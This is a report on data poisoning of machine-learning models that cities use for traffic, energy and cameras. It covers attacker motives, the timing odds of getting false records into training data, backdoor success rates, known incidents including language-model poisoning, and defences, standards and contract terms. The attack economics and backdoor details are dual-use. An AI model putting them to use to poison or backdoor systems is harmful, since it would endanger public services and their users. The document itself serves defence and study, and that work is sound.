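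An attacker who can reach only one city has less influence over a model trained on data from many cities. Suppose a vendor trains its model on 10,000 records from each of 170 cities, and someone adds 500 false records in one of them. The false records make up about 5% of that city's data but only 0.03% of the vendor's. If they describe something common to all the cities, such as the appearance of a truck, the genuine records will probably outweigh them.

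A model with more customers also has more people who might report a fault. A haulage firm that wants one city's cameras to miss its trucks gains nothing from errors in 169 other places, and each of those errors makes discovery more likely. A shared model is a better target for someone who wants to cause widespread damage and can reach the vendor's data or staff.

### What different attackers would gain

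Electricity customers have a motive to falsify their meter readings and access to the meters. Someone who makes a home meter report 70% of actual use immediately saves 30% on the metered part of the bill, regardless of what the utility's theft detector has learned. If the utility also trains the detector on those readings, the fraud becomes harder to find without any extra effort by the customer. The loss from one home is small, but if many customers did the same, the detector could become worse at finding theft in general.

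Residents who want drivers to avoid their street could falsely report slow traffic, which can divert some drivers the same day. To change what a navigation service treats as normal, they would have to keep this up for weeks or months. The service might then continue to send drivers elsewhere after the false reports stopped, until it had collected enough accurate data. This would be easiest on a quiet street, but there would be less traffic to divert. Residents can also ask the city for speed humps, which are legal and last longer.

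Contractors often have the best access, because a labeller or a database administrator can change records that the city's own checks have already passed. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who typically cause obvious damage, from insiders recruited by someone else to plant a subtle fault. The Berkeley survey suggests that insiders and foreign nations would be among the most effective attackers, according to Route Fifty's *The Riskiest ‘Smart City’ Technologies, According to Cybersecurity Experts* (2021). A contractor could also have a financial motive. A firm paid for each road repair would benefit if a model rated more potholes as urgent, although it could more easily inflate its invoices.

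Criminal groups usually want money, and most city models don't control any. Hershkovitz describes criminals who poison fraud-detection models so that illegal payments go through, and who sell poisoning as a service. Such criminals have more reason to target a bank's fraud model than a model that times traffic signals. A gang that wants to get past a number-plate reader can steal another car's plates instead of poisoning the reader's training data.

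Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about federated learning. An attacker who controls enough phones to damage a shared model could probably make more money by using them to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

A hostile state doesn't need to make a profit and can wait for years. Hershkovitz argues in a memorandum that a state could plant a backdoor in peacetime and trigger it in a crisis, when people rely most on the system. A poisoned demand forecast might leave a power grid short of electricity during a heatwave, and bad traffic models might delay emergency vehicles or troops. Hershkovitz presents these as hypothetical scenarios. The state could also lose its backdoor if the city changed vendors or trained a new model on different data before the crisis.

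### Easier ways to attack a city

Most of these attackers could deceive a live system more quickly than they could poison its training data. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh an attack's benefits against its drawbacks, and live systems are often easier to reach than training data. In their survey, 39.5% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs to the working model, while 6.6% had public training data. Live deception also gives immediate feedback. Simon Weckert could look at the map and see whether his handcart of phones had turned the street red, but someone who poisons a forecasting model may have to wait months and may never see the result.

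Ransomware suits criminals better than poisoning training data because it comes with a way to demand payment. Criminals used it against Atlanta in 2018 and Baltimore in 2019. An attacker who can get into a control system can also cause damage directly. The hackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 did so by opening circuit breakers remotely. Poisoning is less direct because a model has to learn something false and an operator then has to act on it.

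Timing is another difficulty. Wikipedia publishes its copies on a known schedule, but city vendors rarely announce when they retrain. Suppose a vendor retrains once a year, on the latest 90 days of data, and an attacker who doesn't know the date runs fake phones for 30 days. The chance that any of the false data gets into the training set is

(90 + 30) / 365 = 33%

and the chance that all of it does is

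(90 − 30) / 365 = 16%

The attacker could run the phones all year, but this would cost more and give the company more time to notice them. The timing is easier if the company retrains its model weekly, although honest data from the following weeks may then replace the false records. Timing is easiest with a model that learns from several years of records, because the exact date hardly matters.

Some of the worst outcomes are prevented by engineers who reject bad recommendations and by fixed limits such as a traffic signal's conflict monitor. CISA advises cities to plan and train for manual operation of all critical functions, so that staff can disconnect a system they no longer trust. These measures can stop a harmful action, but they don't help if the model fails to raise an alarm and staff have no reason to distrust it.

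Poisoning has an advantage when the attacker needs the same error many times. In the truck-counting example, disguising every tanker on every trip would be expensive and easy to spot. The fuel company could bribe one labeller for less, and the drivers wouldn't have to do anything. Poisoning also makes sense for people who already supply false data for another reason, as electricity thieves do.

### The record of real incidents

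As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately poisoning the training data of a machine learning model that a city was using. The three incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning an operational threat and describes four "real-world" cases, but none involves a city service. Two are research demonstrations, one with web datasets and Wikipedia and the other with a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a third is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

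The Pravda network is a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which AI developers often use as training data. These counts measure how much material the network placed, not how much it changed any model. A city chatbot could repeat the network's claims, although the network mainly covered the war in Ukraine rather than city services.

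A more recent report, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), also concerns language models. This entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents describes a covert industry in China that feeds false data to large AI models. Its summary is AI-generated and doesn't mention traffic, water or any other city system.

Surveys can find incidents that companies never made public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Of the 24 who said yes, two described poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The survey doesn't identify the company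 or the product, but cities also buy models from vendors that hire labellers, so this case is probably the closest to their situation.

The same survey helps explain why so few practitioners worry about poisoning. The most common reason they gave for considering it irrelevant was that outsiders couldn't reach their data, followed by the nature of their application and doubts that anyone would want to attack it. When asked about their main security challenges, they mentioned ordinary problems such as access control 35 times and poisoning seven times.

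The lack of known poisoning cases in cities is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack might look like drift, and a vendor that discovered one would have little reason to disclose it. Ransomware criminals have to announce themselves to get paid, so public records of cyberattacks are likely to contain much more ransomware than poisoning, even if poisoning were fairly common.

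Even an engineer who finds bad training data may not be able to tell where it came from. One respondent in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described a malware detector that became less accurate after retraining, because one family of malware dominated the new data. The drop in accuracy looked like the result of poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

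## What protects the training data

A city or vendor can check data when a device sends it, while it is stored, during training, and before a new model goes live. Each check leaves gaps. For instance, a certificate that proves which camera took a picture doesn't protect against a worker who later gives the picture a false label.

### Checking devices at the source

Device authentication confirms which device sent a reading. A city can give each traffic detector a secret key to sign its readings, and the server rejects any reading without a valid signature. This blocks readings from fake detectors, but it doesn't help if someone steals a key or parks a van over a loop detector so that it accurately reports a vehicle that isn't queuing.

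A city can't issue keys to every resident's phone, and simpler checks on phones are easy to get around. Wang and colleagues considered several in their study of Waze. A service can check that a phone's internet address belongs to a mobile network, but an attacker can send fake traffic through a mobile data plan. Disposable phone numbers defeat verification by text message. An attacker can get around a strict limit on reports per account by using more accounts. If the service ignored every report that conflicted with others, an attacker could shut it down on any road by contradicting the real drivers.

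They proposed that phones should instead prove they had once been physically close to other phones. When two phones appear to be within about 80 metres of each other, the server sends one of them a random code, which that phone broadcasts as the name of a Wi-Fi network. The other phone must be nearby to pick up the name, which it then returns to the server. In tests with two cars averaging 65 mph on a highway, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

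The server records each success as a link between the two phones, and over time the links form a network. Simulated cars are never physically near other cars. Their owner can link them to each other by passing the codes along, but can link them to real drivers only by having someone carry physical phones around.

The server then spreads trust through the network, starting from a few known Wi-Fi access points, such as those in hotels. Suppose a real driver's phone has ten links, one of them to an attacker's phone. The driver's phone passes a tenth of its trust to the attacker's. If the attacker's phone splits this among 100 fake devices, each gets about a thousandth of the trust that the driver's phone had. Fake devices therefore end up near the bottom of the ranking.

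Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake devices. When all the fake devices depended on one physical phone, the program ranked a random fake device below a random real user more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to reduce this to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Smaller groups of fake devices were somewhat harder to find, and the figure for a group of 20 was 90%.

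The researchers generated these meetings from a general model of how people encounter each other, so the numbers could differ in a real city. The service also has to decide how many low-ranked devices to block. In one test the researchers marked the bottom 10% as fake, which would be 1,100 of the 11,000 devices. Even with a perfect ranking, the service would then block 100 real users. These would probably be people who rarely drive or who live where few others use the app, so blocking them would remove data from districts that already have little.

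The method limits the number of fake devices but doesn't check what a device reports, so one real phone could still create a false jam on an empty road. Simon Weckert's 99 phones were real, so they could have passed the Wi-Fi test whenever another user drove by.

### Where to put trusted sensors

A sensor that the city controls can show whether residents' phones are reporting real traffic. Few cities can afford one on every road, and *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) studies where a limited number would help most. In the paper, "data poisoning" means false reports that mislead a live routing system. The study did not test training data, but a city could use the same sensors to check records before training on them.

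Their model gives each road a travel cost that rises steeply with traffic:

cost = fixed cost + w × (traffic / capacity)⁴

where w sets the importance of congestion. If a road is half full but false reports make it look completely full, the congestion part of its cost appears 16 times as high. The routing program then sends drivers elsewhere for no reason.

Yu and colleagues used a standard model of the roads in Anaheim, California, with 914 road segments in 27 zip code areas. They considered 27 possible attacks, each exaggerating the traffic in one area. For each attack, they calculated how a planner who knew about it would route drivers, and then grouped attacks that called for similar routes. Twenty attacks made little difference to the best routes and formed one group. The other seven formed four groups.

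The program places sensors to distinguish groups of attacks that call for different routes, since a planner doesn't need to tell apart attacks that call for the same ones. It gives priority to the pair of attacks that is hardest to separate. With sensors in five areas, the routing cost came close to the best possible, but choosing the areas at random sometimes left it much higher.

The study supports putting reference sensors where a false report would change a decision, rather than spreading them evenly. But it considered only eight routes, so areas that don't affect those routes get low priority for sensors. A model trained on data from the whole city would still learn from false reports in those areas.

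The test was also easier than a real attack would be. The planner knew in advance which kinds of attack were possible, and the published settings imply an average false increase of 30 times a road's capacity. A rule that rejected impossible traffic counts would catch an increase that large without any extra sensors.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes even one label in the file, the hash will be different. An engineer who kept the original hash can detect the change, but an intruder who can edit the file may also be able to replace the stored hash. To prevent this, the data's owner can create a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the owner signed that exact hash.

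A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root. Dahme proposed one for vehicle recordings, after the truck-sound experiment showed how few labels an attacker might need to change. With four recordings, it works like this:

1. For each recording, the program hashes its identification number, its label and the hashes of its sound and spectrogram files. This gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
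2. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄.
3. It hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, which the data's owner signs.

Suppose someone later changes the label of recording 3 from "truck" to "car". This changes h₃, which changes h₃₄, which changes the root. The training program recalculates the root, finds that it doesn't match the signed one, and stops. An engineer who saved the whole tree will see that h₁₂ is still correct, so the problem must be in recording 3 or 4.

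An auditor can also use the tree to check one recording without seeing the others. To check recording 3, the auditor needs only the recording, h₄, h₁₂ and the signed root. With 10,000 recordings, the auditor would need about 14 hashes in addition to the root. A vendor can therefore give a city the root for each training set and keep the data secret. In a later dispute, the vendor can't swap in a cleaner dataset without the auditor noticing.

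Dahme lists hashes of the spectrogram files as a way to detect label flipping, but that attack changes the labels without changing the spectrograms, so the hash has to cover the labels too.

Even a complete tree shows only that the records haven't changed since someone signed them. If the labeller originally chose "car" for recording 3, the tree preserves that false label with a valid signature. It would also preserve a picture from a camera that someone has turned, or a speed from a phone in a handcart. Dahme calls cryptographic checks the only reliable defence, yet lists among the possible attackers a compromised labelling company, which could sign its own false labels.

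Signatures can still help after someone discovers a false label. The NSA recommends that whoever makes a change sign it, and that the database keep a permanent history of changes. An engineer can then find every other label by the same worker. Keeping this history may conflict with privacy rules that require a city to delete pictures of number plates after a few weeks. The city could keep the hashes, but nobody could recheck the labels against the pictures.

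### Removing outliers

Outlier removal means leaving out records that differ greatly from the rest. The NSA recommends this kind of filtering before every training run. A common rule removes any record more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures how far records typically lie from the mean.

Suppose crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes on 360 days of the year and 50 minutes on the five days when the approach road floods. The mean is 10.5 minutes and the standard deviation is about 4.7, so the three-standard-deviation rule removes anything above about 24.5 minutes, including all five flood days. A model trained on the remaining records would forecast 10 minutes during the next flood, when an ambulance dispatcher might most need an accurate figure.

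The rule can also remove a whole district's data. If 97 air-quality sensors read 20 and three sensors in an industrial district correctly read 60, the upper limit is about 42, so the training data excludes the most polluted part of the city. Comparing each sensor with its own past readings avoids this but helps an attacker who changes the readings in small steps, as in the water-plant experiments. It is safer to set unusual records aside and have someone compare them with weather reports or roadwork permits.

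Outlier removal also misses false records that look ordinary. For example, a picture of a truck labelled "other" is a normal picture with a normal label, and only the combination is wrong. Outlier removal may also discard accurate reports if false ones outnumber them, as with the navigation system Sboing.

### Robust fitting and extra data

Robust fitting keeps all the records but limits how much unusual ones can influence the model. The median is a simple example. Suppose five honest phones report delays of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13 minutes, and four fake ones report 40. The mean is 24.2 minutes, but the median is 13, an honest value. With six fake phones, the median jumps to 40. Robust fitting therefore works well against a minority of fake records, but fails where they outnumber honest ones locally, even if they are a tiny share of the city's data. It can also give too little weight to real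 but rare events, such as the five floods.

The NSA also suggests combining several models, because false records may affect only some of them. Suppose engineers divide the data into 15 parts and train a separate model on each. Three false records can affect at most three models, so if the other 12 agree, the majority answer stands. But each model trains on much less data. The Ann Arbor vehicle classifier had only 86 training images of commercial trucks, so each of 15 models would get about six.

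It also suggests outnumbering false records by adding more good data, including slightly altered copies of existing records. This works best when the good data contradicts the false data. It may do little against a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with language models. A program that copies existing records will also copy any poisoned ones that nobody has identified. In the lidar experiment by Lazrag and colleagues, artificial examples made the attack more successful.

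### Cleaning data with 22 verified pictures

An engineer who has already found a few poisoned records can use them to look for others. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Jagielski and colleagues also used. Of the 50,000 pictures in the training set, 500 were poisoned. All the attacks were clean-label and altered the pictures only slightly. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of pictures altered in this way.

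The method needs just 22 pictures that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A neural network, trained beforehand on a different collection, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The program compares every unchecked picture with the 22 checked ones and gives more weight to those it resembles. It then calculates

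poison score = weight of the poisoned pictures / weight of all 22 pictures

and removes the picture if the score is at least 0.5. For example, if a picture is so similar to the two poisoned ones that each gets 50 times the weight of a clean one, the score is

(2 × 50) / (2 × 50 + 20 × 1) = 0.83

and the program removes it.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without cleaning | Success after cleaning |
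|---|---|---|
| Three attacks that target one picture | 15–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus backdoor | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets backdoor | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG backdoor | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended backdoor | 94% | 46% |

Against the attacks on a single picture, the program found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in every setting. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, including some clean pictures. EPIC, a rival filter, reduced attack success to the same 5% in one of these tests but removed about 40% of the data. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials of each attack, so 5% means one trial succeeded. The results for backdoors are much less reassuring, because an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works 46% of the time.

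The choice of clean pictures mattered more than their number. The program wrongly removed about 200 clean pictures when the chosen ones came equally from all ten classes, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers picked them at random without balancing the classes. A city would probably need checked examples from every district, season and type of vehicle, or the program might remove genuine records from any that were left out.

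Someone also has to find the first two poisoned pictures, which is realistic after an investigation but not for a city with no sign of an attack. The method could fail if the attacker makes the poisoned pictures differ from one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. They tested only photographs, so it is unclear whether the method would work on meter readings or traffic counts.

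The program looks unsuitable for defending against label flipping. It compares pictures and ignores their labels, so it cannot distinguish a truck picture with a false label from any other truck picture. If the two known poisoned pictures were mislabelled trucks, the program might also remove correctly labelled truck pictures.

### Testing a model before release

Error rates for each class and district can reveal a fault that overall accuracy hides, but only with enough examples. A model that misses one truck in ten still has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of recognising all 30 trucks in a test set, so a perfect score does not fully rule out that miss rate. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with similar confidence takes a perfect score on about 300 trucks. Testing six vehicle types in 20 districts, by day and by night, means 240 groups, or 7,200 pictures at 30 per group. A city with less money could start with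 the groups where an error would do the most harm.

City staff should label these test pictures themselves and keep them secret, so that the vendor can't train on them. They should use the same pictures for every release, so that a change in the results reflects a change in the model. They will also need a second, newer set, because the fixed one will eventually contain too few modern vehicles. Neither set will reveal a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

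Engineers can compare the new model with the previous one without labels, by running both on a week of live pictures and looking at the pictures where the models' outputs differ. In the truck-counting example, an engineer who saw that the new model had stopped counting tankers would have good reason to investigate. This comparison would miss a fault that was already in the previous model, or one that grew a little with each retraining, as in the water-tank example, so operators should also keep a much older model for comparison.

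A person should approve a new model before it controls anything important. Approval has little value if the person sees only an accuracy figure, and a service that retrains every week may leave little time for review. A program can first apply fixed limits, such as blocking any model that misses 5% more trucks than the last one, and refer the blocked models to an engineer.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier model, can restore a service within minutes if the operator has kept a copy. But if the false records are still in the database, the next retraining will bring the fault back. Operators therefore need old copies of the data as well as the model.

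### The May 2025 guidance on AI data security

The NSA and its partners, which include cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, wrote their 2025 guidance for organisations that use AI, including operators of critical infrastructure. Unlike the 2023 smart-city guidance, it deals directly with training data.

It asks companies that supply datasets to attach a hash to each piece of raw data and to check periodically whether the original source has changed. Suppliers should remove or flag altered items. When they publish a dataset, they should certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Developers of large general-purpose models should give similar assurances about their training data, ideally with test results showing how well their filters work.

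Organisations that use the data should check it before accepting it, sign it on arrival, and discard any download whose hash doesn't match. They should store it in a signed database that records every change. If the database fails its security check at the start of a training run, they should stop the run and audit the whole database. If an organisation lacks the resources to check data collected from the web, the NSA advises against using the data until the organisation has some way to establish trust in it.

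The document recommends these measures as practical steps, but they are not binding and it sets no penalties. A regulator or a city could make them compulsory through a rule or a contract.

The NSA suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poisoned records could honestly certify this, so buyers should also ask how the supplier checked for them.

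The guidance's most detailed advice on data sources concerns datasets collected from the web. Its general measures also apply to a city's own cameras and meters, but it contains little about sensors that someone has physically deceived.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its training data rules for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. They will require the developer, or "provider", to use training and test data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data will also have to suit the place where people will use the system, so a model trained only on motorway data might not be acceptable for city streets.

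The Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or ready-made model components. If a system continues to learn after release, providers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort its future inputs, as can happen in predictive policing. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular filter or an acceptable poisoning rate. Some products can meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products.

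For road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a "safety component". The law firm McCann FitzGerald describes this as "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The European Commission has published examples from its draft guidelines:

| Use | Safety component in the Commission's draft? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting signals | Yes |
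| Recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes |
| Sensing pressure in the drinking-water supply | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Analysing traffic without directly changing signals | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Predicting when infrastructure needs maintenance | No |
| Monitoring an energy grid's network for cyberattacks | No |

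Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on the provider's intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*. A truck detector that protects a weak bridge would probably be high-risk, but the same detector probably wouldn't be if it were used to plan roadworks. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human approval doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. But Google's Green Light would probably fall outside the category because it analyses traffic and doesn't change signals itself. The draft guidelines also exclude electricity demand forecasts, although researchers have repeatedly studied how to poison them.

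The examples come from a non-binding draft of May 2026 that predates the current definition of a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from that definition systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, where safety is not involved, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could argue that its adaptive signals are not safety components because they only reduce delays and a conflict monitor prevents collisions. The Commission's draft treats traffic signals as safety components, but the Commission has not yet published final guidelines.

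The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the infrastructure uses in the table, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by separate EU safety rules, such as lifts. These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authority using it must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design stays the same. A private water company could therefore keep an older system outside the rules for longer than a city could. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change in design.

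Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500 notes. A city that buys a chatbot built on such a model can read the summary, but the summary is unlikely to show whether anyone poisoned a particular document.

### What a city can put in a contract

A vendor that owns its model can refuse to hand over the model or its training data. A city can still require certain information, tests and rights as a condition of buying the service.

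A city should first ask the vendor where the training data comes from, which companies label it, how often the vendor retrains its models, and whether the city's own data is used to train models for other customers. The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet is a good starting point. The contract should require the vendor to report any changes to its answers, since it could replace its labelling company the month after signing.

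The city can then require the measures that the NSA only recommends, including signed records of changes, a certificate for third-party data, and a description of the checks behind that certificate. For each new model, the vendor should also give the city the signed Merkle root of its training set. If the city later suspects poisoning, an independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can inspect the data and check whether it matches the root.

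Testing rights are probably the most valuable, because they don't depend on the vendor's honesty about its data. The contract could give the city 14 days to run its secret test pictures through each new version. It could also set a maximum error rate for each important class and district. The vendor would have to keep the previous version and restore it within, say, an hour of a request. For a service that retrains every week, 14 days is too long, so the parties could agree on automatic tests for routine updates and a full review every three months.

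A contract should also cover what happens after an attack. It could require the vendor to notify the city within 72 hours of finding poisoned data, even if the data came from another customer. The vendor should preserve the affected records and old models, and pay for retraining if its staff or subcontractors were responsible. The city needs the right to switch off the model and run the service manually without a penalty.

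The European Union's AI Act will help somewhat with suppliers further up the chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A city that only uses the system is not part of this agreement and must negotiate its own access. A city that changes a system's purpose can become the provider. The original vendor must then usually supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

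A small city may have little power to insist on any of this, especially if the vendor serves thousands of others. Several cities can buy together, use the same contract terms and share the cost of an auditor. If a vendor still refuses independent tests, the city can limit the product to advice that staff can check, or choose a service that follows a fixed rule.
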